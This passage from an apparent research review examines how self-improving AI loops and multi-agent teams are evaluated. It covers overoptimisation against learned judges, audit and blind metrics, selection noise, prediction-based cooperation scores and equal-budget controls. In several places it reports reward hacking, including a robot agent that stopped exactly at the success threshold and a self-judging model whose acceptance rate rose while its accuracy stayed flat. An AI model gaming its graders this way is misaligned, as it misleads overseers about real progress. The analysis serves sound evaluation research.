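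The resulting agent scored 7.17 for goal completion on the hard tasks and 8.31 on the full set. Yu and colleagues argue that rewarding several qualities reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. That is plausible if the judge makes different mistakes about each quality, but if it overrates warm and wordy replies, all the ratings could rise together. The goal scores come from SOTOPIA's model-based evaluation, which also supplied the training signal, so we can't use them to tell whether the gap between model and human ratings has narrowed since 2024.

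### Optimising against a learned judge

Human ratings are expensive, so it is hard to track a gap like this through a long period of training. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. At first both scores rose, but with further optimisation the gold score fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Stopping early would have kept a real gain, but the right time to stop could not be identified from the smaller models' scores alone.

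Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a more recent study by Zhou, in which a language model judged its own answers as it trained. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20 per cent in all three runs. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the same wrong answers. Checking the result with a second model would therefore have given a researcher little warning, even though that model had played no part in training.

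Researchers report similar problems in several other systems. MASS used a single model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from model judges improved while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. The Red Queen Gödel Machine used a panel of graders that included one from the system itself. When the researchers left that grader out, the system's proof-writing program no longer beat a human-designed rival but scored about the same (4.03 against 4.08). In R²Flow, most of the changes that a reward-based filter accepted raised the training reward but lowered a verified score on held-out tasks.

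### Research loops with audit and blind metrics

Executable tests do not remove the problem if a system keeps optimising against the same ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied loops in which a language model tries to improve the code that trains or prompts another model. In each iteration it proposes an edit, the computer runs the edited code, and the loop keeps the edit if a score improves. The researchers measured the results in three ways:

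- The in-loop metric decides which edits the loop keeps.
- The audit metric uses other data to test the ability that the researchers want. The model that proposes edits never sees it, but some versions of the loop read it every ten iterations and may undo recent edits.
- The blind metric uses yet more data. No part of the loop reads it, and the researchers calculate it once per run.

The audit metric is therefore independent for a loop that never reads it, but not for one that does. The four tasks used these tests:

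| Task | In-loop | Audit | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model | Text like the training data | Two other text collections | Another text collection |
| Teach a model to follow instructions | Win rate on 500 instructions | General knowledge, and instructions with checkable requirements | Win rate on 500 new instructions |
| Teach a model to reason | School maths problems | Science questions and harder maths | Other school maths problems |
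| Improve a prompt program | Easy science questions | Harder science and common-sense questions | Other science questions |

After 300 iterations, the plain loop's audited gain was 38 to 49 per cent of its in-loop gain, depending on the task. The average across tasks was 44 per cent on the audit metric and 41 per cent on the blind metric.

The other half of the gain may still be real. The tests differ in kind, so a model that has improved at school maths may improve less at science questions, and a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other. Comparisons between methods on the same tests are more reliable. The most revealing is with a random search, which drew edits at random from a fixed list of the language model's first batch of suggestions. Each cell in the table below gives the in-loop gain and then the audited gain, which is approximate because it comes from multiplying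 the published averages. The gains are reductions in loss for the first task and percentage points for the others.

| Task | Plain loop | Random search | Modified loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model | 0.142, 0.058 | 0.073, 0.057 | 0.139, 0.108 |
| Follow instructions | 8.9, 4.1 | 4.1, 3.3 | 8.8, 7.0 |
| Reason | 11.7, 4.4 | 5.6, 4.1 | 11.5, 8.5 |
| Improve a prompt program | 9.4, 4.6 | 5.0, 4.0 | 9.3, 7.6 |

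The plain loop did about twice as well as random search on the in-loop metric, but only slightly better on the audit metric. Anyone who looked only at the in-loop metric would have concluded that the model's ability to learn from earlier results helped a great deal, when most of that advantage disappeared on other tests.

He and colleagues trace the problem to repetition. The model edited different lines of code but kept proposing the same few kinds of change. Their modified loop steers the model towards neglected kinds of edit, rejects near-copies of recent ones, and undoes recent work when the in-loop gain exceeds the audited gain by too much. The modified loop raised the audited share of the gain from 44 to 79 per cent, and the blind share from 41 to 74 per cent, with almost no loss on the in-loop metric.

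The modified loop reads the audit metric, so the 79 per cent could partly reflect selection on that metric. The three versions that read it each scored 5 percentage points lower on the blind metric than on the audit metric, but the four versions that never read it also scored 3 to 4 points lower. Leakage through the audit metric therefore probably accounts for only a point or two. Steering and rejecting copies raised the audited share to 71 per cent without access to the audit metric, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

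### How a loop can report progress without improving

A loop that never finds a better system can still appear to make progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove this for a simple case. A loop scores its starting system and then *N* proposals on the same development set, the tasks it uses to make choices. It accepts any proposal that scores higher than its current system. None of the proposals is better than the starting system, and the scores differ only through independent random noise.

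The loop always holds the system with the highest score so far. By symmetry, the second score has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

A loop that found no real improvements would still be expected to report 2.9 in 25 proposals, 4.2 in 99 and 6.5 in 1,000. A loop that reports six improvements in 1,000 attempts may therefore have found none.

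The reported gain also grows with the number of proposals. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain after 99 proposals is 2.51σ. If luck typically moves a test score by 2 points, the reported score would rise by about 5 points with no real improvement. The average gain in an audit on new tasks would be zero, provided the audit's errors don't favour the selected system.

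Real loops differ from this model. Scores on a shared set of tasks tend to err in the same direction, which reduces the effect. If they all erred by the same amount, the loop would accept no changes. Many loops also require a minimum improvement before accepting a change. The numbers are therefore useful for comparison but can't be subtracted from a published gain.

The same reasoning applies to any development set that researchers use repeatedly. How much it matters depends on the number of candidates they score, including versions they abandon. Using the final benchmark to choose which version to report adds more candidates, so the benchmark stops being an independent test. Researchers rescored 23 winning candidates in a system called Athanor, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of ImageNet, a collection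 of labelled pictures, and of the Kaggle data-science competitions, which found less overfitting from reuse than worst-case theory predicts.

They recommend several controls, each for a different doubt:

- A final test on tasks that played no part in any choice, including the choice of settings or of which version to report.
- A null control, which runs the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Any gain that remains is due to selection.
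- A rule for accepting changes that allows for chance, for example by scoring close candidates several times.
- A comparison with another method that uses the same resources, such as taking the best of many independent attempts.
- At least two complete runs of the loop from the same starting point, each with its own audit.
- A check of any model judge against tests or expert labels, using outputs from after the optimisation.

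Shao and colleagues could have run a null control by shuffling the prediction errors among the engineers before matching them. Any rise in FTM calculated from the shuffled errors would then come from selection alone.

To see how common such controls are, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. By their count, 60 per cent evaluated the system on tasks not used in selection, 22 per cent audited two or more complete runs, and 19 per cent had a null control. An AI assistant did most of the classifying, and it was too generous about evaluation. A person also classified a random sample, and a third reader settled the disagreements. For the 22 studies of self-improving systems in that sample, the first two figures fell to 45 and 14 per cent. These lower figures are probably closer to the truth, though the sample is small.

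### Gains that carried over

Optimised and independent scores often rise together. Human assessors judged search results better after they were reordered by Umbrela's grades, and people rated the trained SOTOPIA agents above the untrained one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected further cases from self-improving systems. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which rewrites the software around a coding model, raised its accuracy on the 60 problems it used for development from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The researchers then froze the software and tested it on two other programming benchmarks, where it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. Those gains are much smaller than the 42.4 points gained in development, but large enough to be useful. In a separate study of reusable skills for agents, 9 of the 11 skills that did best in validation also improved results on the test.

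In other cases the benefit shrank with each round. ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart traces, cut its error rate on its feedback set from 39.63 to 21.33 per cent over three rounds. Its average gain on seven outside benchmarks was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when performance on three of the benchmarks got worse. The first-round gain was real, but someone who checked only then would have missed the later decline, and someone who checked only the feedback set would have had no reason to stop.

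We can't tell from these examples how often gains carry over. Of the 90 self-improvement studies, 64 reported too little to compare development and audit scores, and researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when the result is striking. But the examples do show that gains in an optimised score sometimes carry over. The gap between development and audit scores depends on the method, the judge and the length of the optimisation, so researchers have to measure it each time.

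### Whether benchmarks create what they measure

All of these comparisons assume that the target of measurement, such as a relevant document or a correct answer, is stable. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that evaluation also changes the target. Turning a broad idea such as reasoning into tasks and scores involves a theory of what reasoning is. Researchers then treat a high score on the benchmark as evidence of reasoning and design systems to earn it. In time they come to understand "reasoning" as whatever those systems do, and stop looking for anything the benchmark leaves out.

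This goes further than Goodhart's law, which describes a measure drifting away from a fixed goal. According to Kalaitzidis, the goal moves towards the measure, which closes the gap that would have exposed the problem. His main example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for machines that learn by themselves in the real world. They criticise current systems for learning almost nothing after release. But Kalaitzidis argues that their own tests still reward success on well-defined tasks with fixed solutions, which a system could achieve without learning in the way the proposal describes.

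His remedy is to start with the claim. Researchers specify the ability, identify the theory behind it, work out which features a system would need to have it, and then ask whether a system without those features could still pass the test. FTM would fail at the last step because an engineer agent that returns the same template every time can get a perfect score.

Outside evidence can still contradict a benchmark. Umbrela gave search results near-perfect scores, but human assessors gave the same results about 0.7. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an even clearer case, a robotics study by a different Wang. The system accepted a change only after the change had passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task, yet in 123 rounds the system never completed the task it was meant to learn. The evaluator counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a certain distance of the target, and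 the agent had learned to stop exactly at that distance. The task was incomplete however the researchers defined a reach.

A defender of Kalaitzidis could answer that people choose these outcomes too. Human assessors follow instructions about what "relevant" means, and those instructions may leave out the same things as the benchmark. This is a fair warning about any single outside measure, but it doesn't make all measures equally dependent on the benchmark. Kalaitzidis accepts that his framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions as well as tests built by his procedure do. Researchers can make that comparison only if they can observe behaviour in new conditions without relying on the benchmark to interpret it.

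His argument is therefore more convincing about definitions than about measurements. A failed program can refute the claim that a team writes working code, whatever its FTM, but researchers must decide what cooperation requires of the agents before the failure can refute the claim that the team cooperates.

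## What counts as cooperation

We need a definition of cooperation before we can tell from a team's results whether it cooperates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. More exactly, agents cooperate when they reach a mutually beneficial outcome and could have reached one that was worse for at least one agent and better for none. If no such worse outcome was possible, they had no opportunity to cooperate. "Welfare" here means how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, as in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), and does not refer to feelings.

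This definition requires comparing a team's result with what its best member would have achieved alone. A team that solves 80 problems out of 100 has cooperated well if that member would have solved 50, and badly if that member would have solved 90. The definition also doesn't count effects on outsiders. Firms that secretly fix prices cooperate with one another at their customers' expense, so more cooperation isn't always better.

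Four other properties are easier to measure, and researchers often measure them instead:

- Predictability: other agents can tell in advance what an agent will do.
- Agreement: the agents give the same answer or support the same plan.
- Stability: no agent wants to leave its coalition or, in a game, would gain by changing only its own action.
- Coordination: the agents' actions fit together, as when one engineer writes a function and another writes code that uses it correctly.

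### Common goals and social dilemmas

Coordination is the closest of the four to cooperation. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes coordination as deciding who does what and in what order, and cooperation as putting a common goal ahead of one's own interests. Drivers need to coordinate on which side of the road to use. They also need to cooperate by staying on that side when crossing over would let them overtake.

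In a common-interest task, all the agents want the same outcome, so they only have to coordinate their actions, but they can still fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which two versions of GPT-3.5 had to make way for emergency vehicles. The researchers had trained one to move right, following US rules, and the other to move left, following Indian rules. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. Neither trained model was selfish, but each followed a sensible rule that the other didn't share.

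In a social dilemma, by contrast, helping the group costs the individual. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs, with player A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores half a point more by defecting, and the same is true for B. If both defect, they score nothing, although they would have scored a point each by cooperating.

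Authors disagree about whether common-interest tasks involve cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes such tasks as problems of "mere coordination" and defines cooperative AI as research on social dilemmas. Dafoe and colleagues include both kinds of task, as does *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), which treats them as two separate lines of research. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025) instead defines "coordination" broadly enough to include resolving conflicts of interest.

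The disagreement matters for the 2024 study by Shao and colleagues. Its manager and engineers all work on the same program, and the study describes no private rewards. On the narrow definition, they have a coordination problem, and matching can't make them more cooperative. On the broad definition, they cooperate to the extent that working together produces better programs than they would otherwise have written. The fraction of trust members (FTM) measures only how well the manager predicts the engineers, which isn't part of either definition.

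### Perfect prediction without cooperation

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for five rounds, and both always defect. Each predicts the other perfectly, so FTM is 100 per cent. No prediction error exceeds the tolerance, so the agents are never re-matched and the coalition lasts all five rounds. Neither agent would gain by cooperating while the other defects. The pair gets the highest possible result on both of the study's internal scores but earns no points in the game.

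Now suppose each player in another pair tosses a coin every round to decide whether to cooperate, and always expects the other to cooperate. Their predictions are right half the time. All four combinations of choices are equally likely, so each player earns an average of half a point per round.

| Pair | Average FTM, per cent | Average points per player per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 100 | 1 |
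| Both always defect | 100 | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50 | 0.5 |

FTM gives the best pair and the worst pair the same score, and ranks the worst pair above the one in the middle.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others do. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this implies each player correctly predicts the others' behaviour. This is true of bad equilibria as well as good ones. When the prisoner's dilemma is played once, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so both players can predict each other correctly and still defect.

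Language models often behave like the defecting pair. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports on experiments in which six models played social dilemmas against one another. They averaged 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative result. Recent models consistently defected when they played a game only once, so an agent that always expected them to defect would rarely be wrong.

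The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. This drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average fell to 0.021. When the models could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each of them did, selection instead raised the average from 0.801 to 0.999. By the end, the models' behaviour would have been easy to predict in both populations, but they cooperated only in the one with contracts.

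A team can get stuck even when its members all want the same outcome. This answers a possible reply from Shao and colleagues, that engineers on the same project have no reason to betray one another. In the stag hunt, another game that Dafoe and colleagues use, two hunters get 1 point each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. Two hunters who always choose the hare predict each other perfectly, and neither would gain by switching alone, though both would prefer to hunt the stag together. Engineers could get stuck in the same way if they each kept making small, safe repairs to a program that they could fix properly only by redesigning it together.

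### The idle engineer, the reviewer and the agreeable panel

An engineer agent that returns an empty file every round is perfectly predictable. If a team has three of these and a fourth engineer whose work always surprises the manager, FTM is 75 per cent, even though the fourth engineer writes all the code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents with partly conflicting aims may do as little as possible while benefiting from the work of others.

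FTM can also penalise a good teammate. Suppose one of four engineers reviews the others' code. The manager expects the reviewer to approve a function, but the reviewer finds that it crashes on an empty list. The team fixes the bug, and the program passes its tests. But because the manager's prediction was wrong, FTM falls from 100 to 75 per cent. The wrong prediction also triggers a re-matching, which cuts the average coalition lifetime over five rounds from 5 to 2.5. In the new ranking, the reviewer comes below the engineers who did what the manager expected.

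FTM doesn't distinguish helpful surprises from unhelpful ones. A reviewer that reported a nonexistent bug would lower the score by as much as one that reported a real bug.

Whether a good colleague is predictable depends on how detailed the predictions are. If the manager had predicted only that the reviewer would report any bugs it found, the manager would have been right. Good colleagues are often predictable in this looser sense. But loose predictions also fit bad colleagues, since "the engineer will write some code" is true of almost any engineer.

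In a similar case from the 2024 study's debate experiment, Shao and colleagues compare two debaters who argue against the death penalty. The order-1 debater expects its teammates to make the common arguments, so it decides to complement them by arguing that the penalty doesn't deter crime. The order-2 debater expects its teammates to build on its earlier points, so it decides to raise new issues, such as botched executions. Shao and colleagues label the first "Good Cooperative Behavior" and the second "Overthinking & Worse Cooperative Behavior". However, both debaters predict what their teammates will say and choose something to add. Raising new issues while teammates reinforce earlier points could be a sensible division of labour. The debater's reasoning alone can't show whether this helped, because that depends on how the speech affected the debate.

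Agreement can be as misleading as predictability. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a consulting firm that asks a panel of language-model agents how to market a new product. The first agent to speak strongly prefers social media, and the others agree. None of them suggests trade shows or business partnerships, so the final plan omits the channels that would have suited the product best. The panel would still do well on the internal scores, because the other agents' answers could be predicted from the first.

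Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias. Each agent that agrees puts more pressure on the next, so a group can become confident in a claim that none of its members was sure of at first. They add that this is more likely when no agent has the job of criticising or checking the others' claims. FTM penalises the kind of teammate that does this job.

Agents can also agree without influencing one another. In another of the paper's examples, five fraud-detection agents are versions of the same model, and all five miss the same new scam. Their agreement raises the system's confidence but adds little evidence, because they share a blind spot.

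### When prediction helps

The best argument for the internal scores is that some joint tasks depend on anticipating a partner. Dafoe and colleagues give an example in which a better prediction causes a better result for both partners. Two researchers each choose between problems C and D. The second prefers C whatever the first does, while the first is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If the first correctly predicts that the second will choose C, both work on C and get 1 point each. If the first wrongly expects the second to choose D, and so chooses D, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5.

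The same could be true of the emergency-vehicle experiment. A model that predicted the other car would move left could have moved left as well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that predicting others can be critical to coordination, especially when agents can't communicate much.

For tasks like these, FTM could be a useful intermediate measure, as blood pressure is in medicine. Patients don't notice lower blood pressure, but trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes, so doctors can use the reading to check on a treatment without waiting for strokes. To use FTM this way, researchers would first have to show that improving the manager's predictions improves the team's results on the task. They would also have to show this for teams that the matching has selected, since selection can weaken the link.

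Better prediction sometimes makes cooperation harder. Suppose two agents know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the last round, there is no later play for defection to affect, so both should defect. If both foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that reason through every step will defect from the start, while agents that look only a step or two ahead may cooperate for most of the game. Dafoe and colleagues use this case to show that reasoning about others' beliefs can undermine cooperation as well as support it.

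Shao and colleagues cite psychological research by Ridinger and McBride suggesting that theory of mind is not enough for cooperation unless people are also willing to return a favour. FTM measures the accuracy of the predictions, but not this willingness.

### Construct validity

Cooperation is what psychologists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to.

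In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) require a measure to correlate with other measures of the same thing obtained by independent methods (convergent validation), and to correlate less with measures of different things (discriminant validation).

In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence that fails the second demand. Three of its parts tested memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and the ability to recognise people's mental states. On average, these parts correlated at 0.28 with one another but at 0.36 with three parts of a test of general mental alertness. Recognising mental states correlated more strongly with vocabulary (0.47) than with either of the other social skills (0.23 and 0.31). These results are no evidence that the test measured a separate social ability.

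To meet the convergent demand, measures must be independent, because two measures can agree just because researchers obtained them in the same way. Campbell and Fiske cite a study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children's general opinions of one another probably contributed a lot to the higher correlation.

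AI benchmarks have similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, which suggests that it may measure reasoning.

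To meet the convergent demand, FTM would have to be higher in teams that also do well on independent measures of cooperation. These might include how much a team's code improves on what its best engineer writes alone, or how often one engineer successfully corrects another's work. Coalition lifetime wouldn't qualify, because it uses the same prediction errors and tolerance as FTM. Campbell and Fiske would treat agreement between two such similar measures as a sign of reliability (consistent measurement) rather than validity.

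If FTM did not correlate with another measure of cooperation, it could still be valid. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks for the same concept may disagree because one is invalid or because their designers understood the concept differently. Some researchers use "cooperation" to mean success in social dilemmas and others use it to mean success in shared tasks, so researchers need to say which kind their claim is about before they choose a measure for comparison.

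The discriminant demand is harder for FTM to meet. FTM would have to correlate more strongly with the measures of cooperation than with measures of other things, such as the easiness of the task or the repetitiveness of the engineers' output. Suppose that across 100 teams, FTM had a correlation of 0.4 with the team's improvement over its best engineer and 0.8 with repetitiveness. That would show some convergence, but we would naturally conclude that FTM mainly measures repetitiveness. FTM is calculated from predictions, so it will almost certainly correlate strongly with any other measure of predictability.

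Researchers also can never finish testing whether a measure meets this demand. Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly different methods as the minimum for convergence, but researchers can only show that a test differs from the alternatives someone has checked. For example, ruling out repetitiveness as an explanation for a score would not rule out easy tasks.

The 2024 study can't settle either question. It reports both an FTM and a pass rate only for teams that use matching, one with an order-1 manager and one with an order-2 manager. The order-2 team usually did better on both measures, but any two teams that differ on both will show a perfect correlation, positive or negative.

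## Experiments that can support a claim of cooperation

To test whether matching makes agents cooperate better, researchers have to form some teams by matching and others without it, keep everything else the same, and compare what the teams achieve together. A convincing study needs several comparisons, because no single one rules out every other explanation for a better result.

### Controls with the same resources

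A matched control uses the same agents, prompts, number of rounds and amount of computation as the method under test, and differs only in how researchers form the team. Three controls would be especially useful for the method of Shao and colleagues:

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the matched teams do better |
|---|---|
| Random teams of the same size | Any small team would have done as well |
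| Teams chosen by skill alone | The matching picked better programmers |
| One agent with the whole team's budget | The extra computation did the work |

Guo and colleagues included a control of the first kind. Their random coalitions had an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.81 for mixed coalitions that the agents chose using the Coalition-of-Thought protocol. So the protocol did more than put agents into groups, although the two conditions may also have differed in group size.

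Many studies compare a team with a single agent but give the single agent a smaller budget. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of language-model teams. It covered 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single model that answered once and the original study also reported a score for several independent answers from a single model, combined without communication. In 53 of the 123, the team was no longer ahead when compared with that second score. Most of those 53 teams had led the single answer by a margin small enough to be noise.

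One of the nine, a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and five agents that debated for two rounds were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's messages, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. Debate looked like an improvement of 4.5 points over a single answer, but it was 3.2 points less accurate than voting without debate.

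A comparison can be useful even when the budgets differ. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a team with a gain only if it beats a single agent that used at least as many resources. If a single agent does at least as well as the team with no more resources, that rules out a gain. The vote in Choi and colleagues' study used less computation than the debate, so it counts against the debate.

Counting model calls can understate what a team costs, because its members also read one another's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) as this number of independent answers:

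$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here *r* is the fraction of the tokens in one independent answer that the model writes rather than reads. If *r* is 0.2, five agents over three rounds make 15 calls but use as many tokens as 23 independent answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, the measured figure was about 22.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested a single agent and five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent and each team had the same allowance of thinking tokens, the text a model writes to itself before answering. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and passes them along a chain of workers. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

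| Thinking-token allowance | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

The teams did better only when the allowance was too small for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. The messages agents pass on are derived from the question and its context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team.

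Real models don't use their context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela made the context harder to use by replacing 70 per cent of its tokens with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent. The benefit of a team can also depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) compared two ways of writing programs with proofs of correctness. Splitting the work among agents was better with Gemini 3, but a single sequence of attempts was better with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

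Other controlled comparisons also suggest that using a team of agents is seldom automatically worthwhile. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) standardised tools, prompts and computation across 260 configurations and found that coordination helps less when a single agent already does well. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that those who propose a multi-agent design for serving users bear the burden of proof. These comparisons don't establish how often teams help in general. Six of the nine studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit were sceptical audits, so that sample is probably biased against teams.

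A tie with a single agent can also hide a modest benefit. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used the same number of model calls to develop prompts for a single agent as for a team of three. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded in 76.9 per cent and the single agent in 75.4 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 7. In the final test, however, the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent.

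If a team beats a single agent on the same budget, the control doesn't show why. The agents may have exchanged useful information, or the team may only have combined models that make different mistakes.

### New partners

Agents that always work with the same partners can come to rely on private habits. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Two agents that train together might settle on "blue" as a signal to play the leftmost card. The signal works between them, but a stranger will think the hint is about colour.

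Researchers test for this by comparing self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play with partners trained separately. If *J*(*x*, *y*) is the average score when agent *x* takes the first role and agent *y* takes the second, the cross-play score of agents 1 and 2 is

$$\mathrm{XP}(1,2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(1,2) + J(2,1)\right]$$

A self-play score well above the cross-play score suggests that the agents depend on conventions that outsiders don't share.

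Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a training method to reduce agents' dependence on familiar partners. It stops agents from basing conventions on arbitrary choices between interchangeable options, such as one colour over another. The paper reported that the resulting agents could play Hanabi with other AI systems and with people. But *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) later tested Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi and found that much of their score still depended on familiar partners. The agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 with separately trained agents and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players.

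*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) had reported a similar pattern in a game based on Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup. Agents trained in self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a program that imitated people, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that program. Experiments with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents designed for the imitation program did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner did.

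Later agents have done better with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on a range of conventions and tested it with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen. It was the only agent tested whose average score exceeded the 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner.

A good score with a new partner may not reflect what the partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a varied set of partners, all of which made onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions, and the soup was worth nothing.

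Language-model agents have trouble with much simpler games. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees which animal is present, and Bob must guess it. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If the two are strangers with no agreed code for the light, Bob would guess right about half the time and the pair would average 0 points, whereas removing the wall guarantees them 5.

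The prompts told the agents to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners, yet pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, however, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Each model had described its own code as the usual or natural one.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75 per cent of cases to doing so in only 5 per cent. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Giving both agents the same general advice about coordinating with strangers led them to choose the safe 5 points consistently, although each pair played only ten games. Newer models don't reliably do better, as GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

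A cross-play test is convincing only if the new partners are different enough. Researchers often train one program several times from different random starting points and pair the results. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut using 22 versions of Other-Play written for the card game Yokai. Eleven were discarded because they played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The shortcut therefore seems safe for this method and game, but the experiment didn't pair agents trained by different methods.

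A cross-play test of the 2024 study would assign the engineers that one manager had selected to a different manager. If their advantage disappeared, the matching would have found engineers who suited the first manager. Such a match could still be useful in a team that stays together, but it wouldn't support the broader claim that the engineers had become better at cooperating.

### Joint results instead of predictions

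Mu and colleagues gave each agent a fixed theory-of-mind order and scored pairs by what they achieved together. The scores don't depend on the agents' predictions, so they could have contradicted the idea that some orders fit together better than others.

In the two-option game described earlier, where agents could see only their partner's previous choice, pairs whose orders differed by one earned the full 75 points (5 in each of 15 rounds) and all the others earned nothing. The researchers started every game with both agents on the same option. Two order-1 agents stayed on that option throughout because each expected the other to switch.

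The other tasks gave similar results. In the first of two navigation tasks, agents had to reach their targets on a grid without blocking each other. Well-matched pairs took about 6 steps, while the others took between 23 and the limit of 30. In Overcooked, well-matched pairs took between 44 and 51 steps on average, and the others took between 84 and the limit of 100.

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that tries to work out its partner's order. It keeps three models of the partner, one for each order from 0 to 2, and counts how often each has predicted the partner wrongly. One version, called Follow-the-Leader, acts on the model with the fewest errors. The other, called Hedge, chooses a model at random but favours those with fewer errors. In the game with one-round memory, they scored as follows when the adaptive agent was player 1:

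| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 72.8 |
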